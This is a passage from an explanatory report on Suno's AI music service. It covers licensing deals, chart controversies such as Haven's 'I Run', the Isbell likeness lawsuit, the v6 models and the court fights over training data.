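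Spotify argues that nobody should have to sort every song into AI or not AI. That is a sensible point about the Nashville songwriter who sings over a Suno backing track, but a weaker reason not to label songs made entirely by a model. Deezer and Qobuz already label those songs.

### Suno's own limits

In August 2026, seven months after the interview, Suno announced download limits, watermarking and fingerprinting, accepting some of the responsibility that Shulman had seemed to refuse. Graham Barlow, in the TechRadar opinion column *Great music is made by people*, took this as a sign that AI companies were starting to see the consequences of unlimited generation. Shulman wrote in a blog post on the company's principles that AI should help people make something new and "not imitate someone else’s work".

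A download limit is well aimed because it applies at the point where a private song becomes a file that someone can upload. It wouldn't stop Shulman and his child from making songs every morning. A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect, and a fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording that software can match against others. Together they could let a streaming service recognise a Suno song even if the uploader doesn't disclose where it came from.

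But the download limits hinder an enthusiastic hobbyist more than a determined fraudster. The fraudster in the example made over $1,400 a month, enough to pay for many Suno subscriptions at $8 each, each with its own download allowance. People can also record a song as it plays. The watermark may work better than the cap if it survives re-recording and the streaming services check for it.

The importance of Suno's limits depends on its share of released AI songs. AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who sell AI music, cites a report by SIQA, which compiles charts of such music. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.4% of the artists who submitted tracks to those charts used Suno, or about 750 of 828 artists from 57 countries. These artists chose to enter a chart for AI music, so they are proud of their work and probably nothing like the people who upload thousands of songs for bots. Udio had also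 stopped letting users download songs, which left Suno with less competition. Suno's share of released AI songs is probably large, but applying the 90% figure to the whole market is a guess. Deezer could provide a much better figure because its detector can identify which model made a song.

### The Velvet Sundown

In summer 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown released two albums of soft psychedelic rock almost back to back. The songs turned up in Discover Weekly, the personal playlist Spotify generates for each user, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). The band soon had more than a million monthly listeners. People began to suspect that it didn't exist, because its photographs looked airbrushed and it never played live. It eventually described itself as a synthetic project with "human creative direction". TechRepublic's *The Rising Challenge of Spotting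 AI-Generated Music* reports that the creators called it an artistic experiment, but that many early fans felt misled.

Shulman's verdict was "flash in the pan", and for this band he may well be right. Spotify counts anyone who has played an artist even once in the past 28 days as a monthly listener, so a million listeners could mean a million people who let one song play in the background. Press coverage of the mystery must have brought in many more out of curiosity, and curiosity fades. In Deezer's surveys, the share of streaming users who would try a fully AI song at least once out of curiosity fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026.

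That verdict looks less safe for AI acts in general. Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* describes AI music as having moved beyond novelty to acts with "living, breathing fans", and Xania Monet has a record deal. The Velvet Sundown showed that an act with no history, concerts or face could reach a huge audience through a recommendation system. The next such act, possibly with better songs, can do the same on any service that doesn't screen for AI.

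If Shulman is right that these acts don't last, Suno loses little, because most of its users never wanted an audience. Many human bands also fade quickly, so a fair test of his claim would compare AI acts with human newcomers that had equally sudden success, and count how many people still played each a year later.

### The hateful songs

Shulman also pointed to small audiences when answering a more serious complaint. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had found hateful songs on Suno. He replied that it had found three songs with ten plays.

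If Suno had been recommending the songs to its users, or if they had become popular there, they would have had far more than ten plays. Some of those plays may even have been the league's own. Any service that lets millions of people type what they like will produce some offensive material, and it is fair to judge the service partly by how far that material spreads.

But Suno's play counts don't include plays anywhere else. Someone who makes a racist song to share with friends will download it and post it in a chat or on a video site, where Suno can't count the listeners. The reply also leaves open why Suno's filters let the songs through, and whether Suno would have removed them if nobody had complained.

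Nor can three songs show how many others there are, because that depends on how hard the league looked. Researchers would need to check a random sample. Suppose they listened to 3,000 Suno songs and found nothing hateful. By a standard rule of thumb, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. At 7 million songs a day, that would still leave room for:

0.001 × 7,000,000 = 7,000 hateful songs a day

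The real number may be far smaller. Suno is best placed to find out, since it has all the songs and their prompts. It could publish how many requests its filters refuse and how many songs it takes down.

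## I Run and other AI songs in the charts

Very few AI songs find an audience, but "I Run", by the British act Haven, was all over TikTok in October 2025. Many people thought the singer was Jorja Smith, a British R&B star, until Smith said on TikTok that it wasn't her. According to Beck's *The music industry is getting used to AI*, Haven had briefly played up the resemblance by putting her name in a hashtag on a post they later deleted. Townsend (2025) reported in *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* that by 1 December TikTok users had made more than 503,000 videos with the song, with 1.95 billion views in total.

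Haven, the producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, released the song on 29 October, and it entered the UK singles chart at number 56. It was in the Top 10 in the next week's midweek update, according to Songfacts' *I Run*. It also reached number 11 on Spotify in the United States, according to the law firm CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026). But FAMM, the independent label that Smith owns, had sent the streaming services takedown notices, and the major ones removed the song on 14 November. The Official Charts Company, which compiles the UK charts, suspended it before that week's final chart. Billboard kept it off the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, citing "dozens" of takedown notices, Complex reported.

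Haven then replaced the vocal and, on 24 November, released a version sung by Kaitlin Aragon, an American who had put out her first single a month earlier. It quickly entered the UK Top 40 and later reached the Top 10. People evidently liked the song without the disputed voice, though publicity around the original also helped.

### How Haven made the vocal

Walker says he sang the original vocal and used Suno to turn it into a woman's voice. He and Donaghue say they prompted the software for "soulful vocal samples" and never mentioned Smith. Before this account emerged, The Music cited a report that the vocals were Walker's own, "run through layers of processing and filtering", a description vague enough to fit almost any dance record. According to MusicRadar's *This isn’t just about Jorja*, FAMM complained that Haven let the confusion grow, first over whether Smith was singing and then over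 whether the voice was AI.

FAMM alleges that Walker used AI to make himself sound like Smith. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* reports further accusations that Haven used four distributors to get around takedowns and that, once the song was a hit, Haven's representatives asked whether Smith would appear on a remix. FAMM ignored the request. The request suggests that Haven saw the value of the resemblance by then, but not that they had aimed for it when they made the track.

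Suno says it blocks prompts that name a known artist. Even if the filter works perfectly, the model can still produce a voice similar to a known artist's, because it has learned which sounds tend to go with which descriptions. Fairly few singers fit a prompt for a soulful female voice over a beat in UK garage, a British dance style. If Smith's recordings make up much of the matching training data, the most likely voice will sound somewhat like hers. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith’s label* raises this possibility, along with deliberate steering and coincidence.

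Users also choose which results to keep. Suppose that one generated vocal in 50 happens to resemble a particular star. Someone who makes 100 versions has this chance of getting at least one soundalike:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A producer who wanted a vocal like Smith's could keep generating vocals until one sounded like her, without typing her name. Walker's prompts and uploads could settle part of the dispute if Suno has kept them, and a lawsuit could force Suno to hand them over.

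### Recordings, songs and voices

The law treats a recording, a song and a singer's voice as different things. Copyright in a recording stops people from copying or sampling the recorded sounds, but US law expressly allows anyone to imitate them in a new recording. A federal judge in New York applied that rule to AI in July 2025, after two voice actors sued Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the judge dismissed the copyright claim over the cloned voices because copyright doesn't protect the qualities of a voice. Universal and Sony are fighting Suno over a separate question, whether a company may copy recordings to train a model.

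Copyright in a song covers the melody and words, whoever sings them. Walker is the credited writer of "I Run", so he earns songwriting royalties from Aragon's version too.

Rights in a voice depend heavily on where the singer sues. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The New York judge let the voice actors proceed with their claim under that state's version of the right. Singers had won such cases long before AI. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. Tom Waits later won more than $2 million from the snack company Frito-Lay over an imitation of his voice.

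Britain has no right of this kind. Smith would probably have to rely on passing off, the rule against misleading the public into thinking one person's product is another's. Complete Music Update thinks the hashtag makes that claim simpler. It cites a Guardian report that many of Haven's posts carried the tag, whereas Beck mentions only one. The number could matter in court because repeated tagging would look much more like a plan to mislead.

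Aragon's version removes most of the problem with the voice, but FAMM says both versions infringe Smith's rights. It wants a share of the songwriting royalties if it can show that AI trained on her catalogue wrote the words and melody. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) also reports this allegation. FAMM says it would divide the money among her co-writers according to how much of the catalogue each had written, so someone responsible for 5% of it would get 5% of the award.

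This case looks hard to win. Walker says he used AI only on the vocals, and even if AI wrote the tune, training on a catalogue doesn't make every new melody a copy of something in it. FAMM would normally need to identify a Smith song that "I Run" resembles. Its claim over her voice is much stronger, but that claim concerns the original version, on which Spotify says it paid no royalties. The version with Aragon's voice is the one that has been earning money.

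The producer K Fresh, whose beat Timbaland put into Suno, could object both to the copying of his recording and to the reuse of his composition. His complaint does not involve voices. Timbaland, an adviser to Suno since October 2024, publicly apologised to him in June 2025.

Suno says its filters stop users from uploading recordings that match existing works. But such a filter can only recognise music it has on file, so it could easily miss an unreleased beat or one by a little-known producer. Timbaland has decades of experience with samples and still uploaded someone else's music in a video for his followers. Ordinary users, who know less about copyright and don't film themselves, probably do the same fairly often.

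### What the charts accept

In January 2026 the most popular song on Spotify in Sweden was "Jag Vet, Du Är Inte Min" ("I Know, You're Not Mine"), a folk-pop ballad credited to a singer named Jacub. It had more than five million plays. After a journalist traced it to people at a Danish music company, the company said that human songwriters had led the process and used AI as a tool to generate Jacub's voice and parts of the music. IFPI Sweden, the record industry body responsible for the national chart, excluded the song under a rule against mainly AI-generated music.

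The British decision on "I Run" had a different basis. The Official Charts Company said its policy was to leave out anything "believed to potentially be infringing", a test that also applies to music made without AI. "Jag Vet" could have charted in Britain if nobody with a claim to it had objected. The first version of "I Run" might have qualified in Sweden if, as Walker says, he used AI only on the vocals.

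Both rules have weaknesses. Under the British rule, a label can get a song removed from the chart by sending takedown notices, before any court has considered whether they are justified. The Swedish rule requires somebody to decide how much AI makes a song "mainly" AI-generated, and the people who know best how much AI was used have a reason to understate it.

The copyright dispute over "I Run" seems a better explanation for its exclusion from the Hot 100 than its AI vocal. Billboard said in November 2025 that it could withhold songs involved in such disputes. DJRobBlog, a music blog, found no formal rule on AI and guessed that Billboard wanted to reserve the Hot 100 for human artists, having already let AI acts onto its genre charts. But in January 2026 Billboard ranked "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", an AI-generated cover of a song by the Belgian star Stromae, at number 172 on its Global 200.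 The rights holders had presumably agreed to the cover, since the credited labels include Universal and Stromae's own label, Mosaert. Billboard could still treat the Hot 100 differently from the Global 200.

Billboard also let an AI song reach number one. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI country act called Breaking Rust, topped its Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts only paid downloads. Hardly anyone buys downloads now. Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* estimates that 3,000 to 4,000 sales are enough for first place on such a chart. At $1.29 each, buying that many would cost:

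3,000 × $1.29 = $3,870

4,000 × $1.29 = $5,160

If the song's owner got back about 70% of the price, as is usual for downloads, the net cost would be roughly $1,200 to $1,500. A buyer would have to spread the purchases over many accounts to avoid notice. Saving Country Music suspects that such manipulation partly explains Breaking Rust's success but offers no direct evidence. A few thousand real fans buying the song would have had the same effect.

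The iTunes charts are even easier to misread, because they rank sales in a single shop and change throughout the day. "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, an AI soul singer made with Suno, was number one on iTunes in the United States and several other countries by 17 April 2026, less than three weeks after its release. TikTok users had put it in more than 300,000 videos, but it had no comparable success on Spotify or Apple Music. Apple doesn't publish the sales behind its rankings. If 4,000 sales a week, or fewer than 600 a day, can top Billboard's country download chart, topping an all-genre chart for one shop may not take many more. IngaRose's Instagram page credits Suno and describes the lyrics as human-written, and Apple did not remove the song.

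In December 2025, Suno was advertising that a song made with it could end up on the charts, according to Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW*. This fits poorly with Shulman's argument that people mostly make songs for their own pleasure, although a company can sell both to those people and to users who want a hit.

The same article describes a debate Billboard hosted on whether AI acts take chart places from people. Willie "Prophet" Stiggers, who heads the Black Music Action Coalition, wanted AI acts kept off human charts and labelled like albums with explicit lyrics. Romel Murphy, who manages Xania Monet, objected to "gatekeeping", pointing out that 1.6 million people a week were listening to one of her songs when the radio company iHeartMedia decided not to play AI music.

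Murphy's objection has some force if a chart is meant to measure what people listen to, because leaving out popular songs makes it less accurate. The objection is much weaker against labels, which don't remove any songs from the chart. Saving Country Music proposes labelling songs that are at least half AI. Deezer's detector could help find those that are entirely AI, but no detector can measure what percentage of a song a machine wrote.

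### The Isbell class action

Musicians can also object to the use of their identities when no hit is involved. On 31 August 2026 the Americana singer Jason Isbell sued Suno in federal court in Boston with David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They proposed a class action, which would let the four sue on behalf of everyone in the same position if the judge agrees. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that none of the 17 counts is for copyright infringement. According to the legal site FindLaw, the theory is that Suno could exploit whatever makes listeners think a song sounds like Isbell without copying any of his songs.

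In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the musicians allege that Suno built a model "to index musicians by name". As evidence, they describe what Suno produced when they typed in names. "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song called "Guy Forsyth". "Ed Calle" produced two Latin jazz songs, with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees. "buddy guy", the name of the Chicago bluesman, produced a slow electric blues whose singer, the musicians say, resembled him in tone and phrasing.

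Most of these examples show that Suno associates artists with the kind of music they play, but not that it captures their identities. Thousands of singers fit the description Suno gave for Isbell's name, "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar". The language model that expands Suno's prompts could have learned from ordinary text that Calle plays Latin jazz on a saxophone, and the music model might never have received his name. The Buddy Guy song is better evidence because it concerns a voice. The musicians could strengthen that evidence by playing such songs to listeners who don't know the prompt and asking whom they hear.

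A second group of claims relies on an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints. The musicians say that Suno measured and stored features of individual voices, including pitch and breathing. The law sets damages at $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 10,000 performers qualified, Suno would owe between $10 million and $50 million. The claims may depend largely on whether Suno kept measurements that could identify each singer or whether training left only general patterns in the model. The musicians will need Suno's internal records to prove that it kept such measurements.

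Suno denies the claims. On 3 November it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that naming an artist to describe a sound is free speech, much as a producer might ask a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, also reports Suno's technical defence that its software turns names into general descriptions, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". This seems inconsistent with Suno's public statement in July that its filters "block or prevent" the use of artists' names, since a user can still type a name and get a song in the right style. The musicians add that people can evade the filter by typing "t a y l o r s w i f t", and that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials on getting around it.

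Suno's other main argument is that federal copyright law lets anyone use a musical style, and that states can't protect style under their own laws. The musicians say they claim no ownership of any style or genre. Midler's case helps them on voices, because the court held that a voice can't be copyrighted and that state law could therefore protect it. But that decision doesn't bind a judge in Boston, and it concerned the deliberate imitation of a famous singer to sell cars. A judge could reasonably see a song made for fun as closer to free expression than to an advertisement.

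Suno's advertising is harder to defend on those grounds. Klein reports that in September the company withdrew an advertisement featuring Mary J. Blige after learning that she hadn't authorised it.

On 24 November the musicians filed a new version of the complaint, with 16 more plaintiffs, including the Chicks and the estate of the soul singer Sam Moore. Suno had argued that the first four plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, and the new plaintiffs cover many of those states. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the new complaint also covers v6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a record company's licence for a recording doesn't include the performer's identity. They say v6 still responds to names, and that when they entered the name of the late salsa bandleader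 Willie Colón, it put his name in the lyrics. If so, the software can't have turned the whole prompt into a description of style.

The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the new filing", which had replaced the complaint Suno wanted dismissed. Houghton treats the denial as a setback for Suno, but Suno can file another motion against the new complaint. As of early December, Kelley had not ruled on free speech, on copyright law's effect on the state claims, or on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

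## The Warner deal and the models it produced

Shulman told the Guardian that Suno's partnership with Warner would show "very strongly" that AI companies and the record industry gain more by working together than by fighting. The companies had announced the partnership on 25 November 2025, when they also settled Warner's lawsuit. In the announcement by Warner Music Group (2025), its chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone".

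Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones. Free users would lose the ability to download their songs, though they could still play and share them on Suno. Paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. Under the deal, Suno would need the agreement of artists and songwriters before using their names, voices or compositions in new AI songs. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner.

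The download limits began on 3 September 2026 and turned out slightly more generous to free users, who get seven downloads in total. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) gives subscribers to the Pro plan 20 a month and those on the dearer Premier plan 60. Subscribers can't sell or release a song until they have downloaded it. At about $96 a year, Pro works out at:

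$96 ÷ (12 × 20) = $0.40 per download

Maggie Reaves, the Nashville writer who produces 200 songs a year, would stay within the limit only if she downloaded little more than one version of each. A fraudster who wanted 3,000 songs would pay $1,200. Premier subscribers can also export without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software. That suits professionals, but it could let a fraudster avoid the download limit unless Suno watches for bulk exports.

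### The questions Shulman left open

Shulman would not discuss three things in January, and only the changes to the service are now public. Rolling Stone India reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms of the settlement, so it is still unclear whether Warner received shares in Suno. Suno probably paid for its past use of Warner's recordings, since a company rarely drops a lawsuit of this size without payment.

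Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno admitted in court on 1 September that it had obtained audio from YouTube to train its earlier models. This partly answers the Guardian's question about the "open internet".

### What Suno released in September

Suno released the models it had promised on 9 September 2026, under the name v6. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) describes the main model, also called v6, as reliable and precise. A second model, v6-wild, is less predictable. Both are for paying subscribers, while free users get v6-mini, which is faster and more efficient.

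Users can now change one word of a lyric without altering the rest of the song, or ask Suno to sample a guitar riff and build a beat around it. In *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Constantin (2026) considers these to be tools for people who already make music. If so, Suno is more interested in professionals now than it was in early 2024. Jack Brody, the chief product officer, told Engadget that musicians often wanted a "brainstorming partner" more than the single best result, and that v6-wild was meant for them (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*).

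Brody said Suno would retire its older models the same day. Songs made with those unlicensed models remain in users' libraries, however, and people can still base new covers and remixes on them.

### What v6 learned from

Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its own user data, and had drawn on technical lessons and users' preferences from the earlier models. Suno was by then adding music from BMG, a large German-owned music company, and from artists at Believe, a French distributor of independent music, and its subsidiary TuneCore. Warner therefore probably supplied most of the licensed music used to train the launch version.

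Brody also said that v6 used no data from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno over the training of its earlier models. He declined to tell Engadget how the models work. Constantin notes that Suno has not said which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. This omission is significant because the whole case for v6 is that its data is licensed.

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" meant only users' preferences. The service makes two versions of each song and records which one the user likes better. The term could also have covered the recordings that people upload, some of which belong to others.

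Even preferences may not be a clean break with the past. A common way to use them is to train a second model that gives every song a score, r, so that the chance of a listener preferring song A to song B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a listener prefers song A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Engineers then adjust the music model until its songs score well. But the scoring model has to process the songs, and before v6 those songs came from models that Suno had trained on unlicensed recordings. If Suno reused the old comparisons in this way, v6 learned something from the old models' music without receiving a Universal or Sony recording. Suno hasn't said which method it used, and it could have collected new preferences on test versions of v6.

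### How the money reaches artists

Suno shares revenue with the companies that license music to it, but Brody would not disclose the terms. He told Engadget that these companies would start earning money from the partnership on the day v6 launched. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*, Kyncl had told investors in August that Warner's AI deals would "contribute materially" to growth in its subscription streaming revenue in the financial year starting in October.

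Constantin wrote that labels would get paid immediately, while artists would have to wait for a product that didn't exist yet. Kyncl promised more in a note to staff that Axios obtained (*Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026). He wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million subscribers, including those who never use an artist's voice or name.

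Warner would still need a way to divide that money. A streaming service can count how often people play each recording, but a new Suno song doesn't play any recording in particular. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Suno pays Warner $30 million a year for a million recordings. If each recording earns the same amount, a band with 40 of them gets:

40 × ($30,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = $1,200

If Warner divides the money by streams instead, and the band has one in every five million of Warner's streams, it gets $6. Warner would also take its own share first, and might put the rest toward an advance the band hasn't paid back. Neither company has published the rule for dividing the money. In October 2025, the day after Universal settled with Suno's competitor Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit, raised the same problem by asking how much of the settlement money would reach artists.

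### What artists can refuse

Warner's opt-in, as announced, gives artists and songwriters control over their "names, images, likenesses, voices, and compositions" in new AI-generated music. It doesn't give performers a choice about whether Suno trains on their recordings. Labels usually own those recordings, so Warner can probably license a singer's albums for training without asking the singer, depending on the contract.

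BMG's August 2026 deal with Suno may be broader than Warner's. It covers both recordings and songs, and pays the artists and songwriters who "choose to participate", according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). Schmahl, in *Suno x BMG*, takes this to mean that BMG's artists must agree before Suno trains on their music. The deal also settles Suno's past use of BMG's music, although BMG had never sued. It supports Shulman's case for cooperation better than Warner's deal does, because Warner got its terms by suing.

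Nobody has said how many artists have opted in, though Kyncl told investors that "many of them want to get involved early on", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. Artists also had little to join when v6 came out, because Suno was still developing the products built around individual artists, which Brody calls "phase two".

The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production style of his songs on Suno, which gives an early idea of those products. He expects this kind of listening to be "huge". But he told Axios it would benefit artists "if there is a way to monetize it", so evidently it doesn't yet make them money.

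### The musicians' union sues the labels

Session musicians who play on other artists' records have no part in any of these opt-ins. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, sued Warner and Universal in New York for licensing its members' recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians. Warner has deals with Suno and Udio, while Universal has settled only with Udio and is still suing Suno.

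The case depends on the "new use" clause in the union's contract with the labels. If a label uses a recording for a purpose that the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned had they originally recorded it for that purpose. For example, musicians who played on an old pop record later used in a film would get what the union's film agreement pays. For certain uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives them a percentage of the label's licensing income. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) argues that training AI is a new use, and that the labels also broke the contract by refusing to identify the recordings they had licensed.

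The labels reply that no union agreement sets a rate for AI training. Universal's lawyers wrote that musicians can't be owed a payment whose size depends on an agreement that doesn't exist, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks*. The two sides are negotiating their next contract, and Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", as Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports. Universal said publicly that it makes responsible AI deals so that artists and songwriters get paid. The guitarist is usually neither the credited artist nor the songwriter, so this doesn't help them.

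Universal's argument about the rate is serious, since the formula does need a number from another agreement. But it would leave musicians unpaid for the very uses nobody had foreseen, which seems an odd result for a clause about new uses. The union's demand for information looks stronger, because a label can say which recordings it licensed, and to whom, whether or not anyone has agreed a price.

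The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy. In their 2024 lawsuits, the labels complained that Suno and Udio were "replacing the work of human artists", and they have since licensed recordings by some of those artists to the same kind of company. In mid-September, Houghton (2026) reported in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' requests to dismiss the case. If he denies them, the union could obtain the confidential AI deals through the pre-trial exchange of documents, and might learn what Suno paid Warner.

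### The terms of Spark

Suno deals directly with independent musicians through Spark, the incubator it announced in June 2026. Members can get grants, marketing support, places at writing camps and a manager to guide them. In return, they must promote each song on several social media platforms and highlight that they made it with Suno, Stereogum reported. A clause headed "Good Vibes Only" bans them from criticising the company.

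Sponsors often ask for publicity, and some also forbid criticism. The clause forbidding criticism is more awkward for Suno because Shulman complains that musicians won't talk about using Suno. Spark pays them to talk about it, but only on the condition that they don't criticise it. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (2026), Shulman described Spark as offering "funding, mentorship and marketing" and didn't mention the clause.

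### Believe changes sides

Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, told the Associated Press in early 2026 that she was particularly worried about AI deals that leave out independent artists, WBUR reported. Believe and TuneCore distribute music by many of those artists, and at first they sided with her against Suno. On 30 April they began automatically blocking songs made wholly or partly with what Believe called "pirate studios", including Suno. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said its detector was "99% reliable" and could identify which model had made a song.

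Ladegaillerie called music from the unlicensed models illegal and said it would stay that way "for the foreseeable future". He warned distributors still accepting it that they were creating "a litigation time bomb". He did not object to AI music as such, and Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* reports that Believe licensed its music to Udio and the AI audio company ElevenLabs at the same time.

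Just over four months later, on 8 September, Believe became Suno's partner. Believe (2026) says that artists who take part will be paid, and that songs made with the new models can be distributed through Believe and TuneCore. Suno's models use Believe's music only from "participating" artists and labels, who can separately opt in to later products. A label may, however, have decided to participate on its artists' behalf.

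Believe attributed its change of mind to "the progress achieved in recent months". Shulman credited "many candid conversations" and called the deal an example of what constructive engagement can do. Both explanations are reasonable, and Ladegaillerie was fairly consistent, since he had objected to unlicensed models and Suno was about to retire its own. But the block surely helped the talks progress, because Suno's users want their songs on Spotify and a large distributor had just closed one of the ways to get them there.

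### Udio and Klay

Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner a few weeks later, so it has licences from two majors to Suno's one. In exchange for Universal's licence, Udio stopped its users from downloading songs, including those they had already made, and many left in frustration. Universal calls this a "walled garden", because AI songs stay on the service that made them and can't compete with Universal's artists on Spotify.

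Users of Udio's planned service, reportedly named Starstruck, would choose a participating artist and recording, then make a cover, a remix or something new from them. The musicians' union says the rights holders would reportedly own the results, but Suno's subscribers may sell the songs they download. Ladegaillerie thinks walled gardens are fine for fans who want to play with an artist's work, but wrong for artists who use AI to make their own music.

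Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, argues that users want "an anchor to their favorite artists". According to WBUR, Udio was also in a weaker position to negotiate with the labels because it has about 25 employees, and fewer users and less money than Suno.

Klay, another AI music company, signed licences with all three majors before launching its service, as Suno's critics say Suno should have done. Its agreement with Warner came in November 2025, within a day of Warner's deals with Udio and Stability AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG generated $1.87bn in calendar Q3 2025* (2025). Klay avoided the lawsuits, but in September 2026 Kyncl was still describing its fan service as forthcoming. By then Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers, which gave it bargaining power, and it had won most of them with models trained without the labels' permission.

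## The court cases over Suno's training data

Shulman said that Suno trained on music from "the open internet", much the same words the company's lawyers had used. In its 2024 answer to the major labels' lawsuit, Suno wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. Shulman would not tell the Guardian what "open" covered, but Suno has since told the courts a good deal about it.

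In its 2024 answer, Suno also admitted that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some owned by the majors. In May 2025 Suno told the majors that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free programs called YT-DL and yt-dlp, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. It formally admitted this on 1 September 2026. It did so again on 20 October, according to *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) from the case-tracking site PayAuthors. Suno denies that any of this was unlawful.

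More details came from source code that hackers took from Suno. 404 Media reported in July 2026 that the code named YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius among the platforms Suno had scraped, meaning copied automatically. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* adds that one dataset, labelled "youtube_music", held over two million clips and 113,879 hours of audio:

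113,879 × 60 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 3.4 minutes per clip

That is about the length of a pop song, so the clips were probably whole tracks. Two million is only a small part of "tens of millions", so most of the training data must have come from other datasets.

### Why "open" doesn't mean free to copy

US copyright protects a recording from the moment somebody makes it, and the owner keeps that protection after putting it online. A label that places a song on YouTube gives YouTube permission to play it, usually for a share of the advertising money. The public can listen, but that permission doesn't cover saving the file, converting it or feeding it to a model, each of which makes a new copy.

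Shulman was right to tell the Guardian that "copyright is a different thing", because "open" describes what Suno's software could reach, and what Suno could legally do with that music depends on copyright. Suno claims that copying music to train a model is fair use, not that music on YouTube is free for anyone to take.

### How the majors found their recordings

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Boston on 24 June 2024, the same day they sued Udio. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* summarises both suits. The labels listed 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not say what it had trained on. Warner left the case in January 2026 after settling.

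The majors had to search the training data themselves to find out what else Suno had copied. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reports that the majors' experts spent two weeks in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers, making a fingerprint of every audio file. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which matches them against a database of known recordings. Suno had agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 but withdrew its consent in July, and the two sides didn't reach a new agreement until October. The results arrived on 15 January 2026.

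Universal and Sony say the search found "millions" of their recordings. This is their own count, but it fits Suno's admission. Fingerprinting is good evidence that a particular recording was in the data, because a cover of the same song would normally have a different fingerprint. In May 2026 the companies asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches.

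### The fair use factors

Both sides argue over two June 2025 rulings by California judges, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judges found that training a language model on books was fair use, at least on the evidence in front of them. Neither ruling binds F. Dennis Saylor, the judge in Boston. Music also differs from books in ways that matter for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work.

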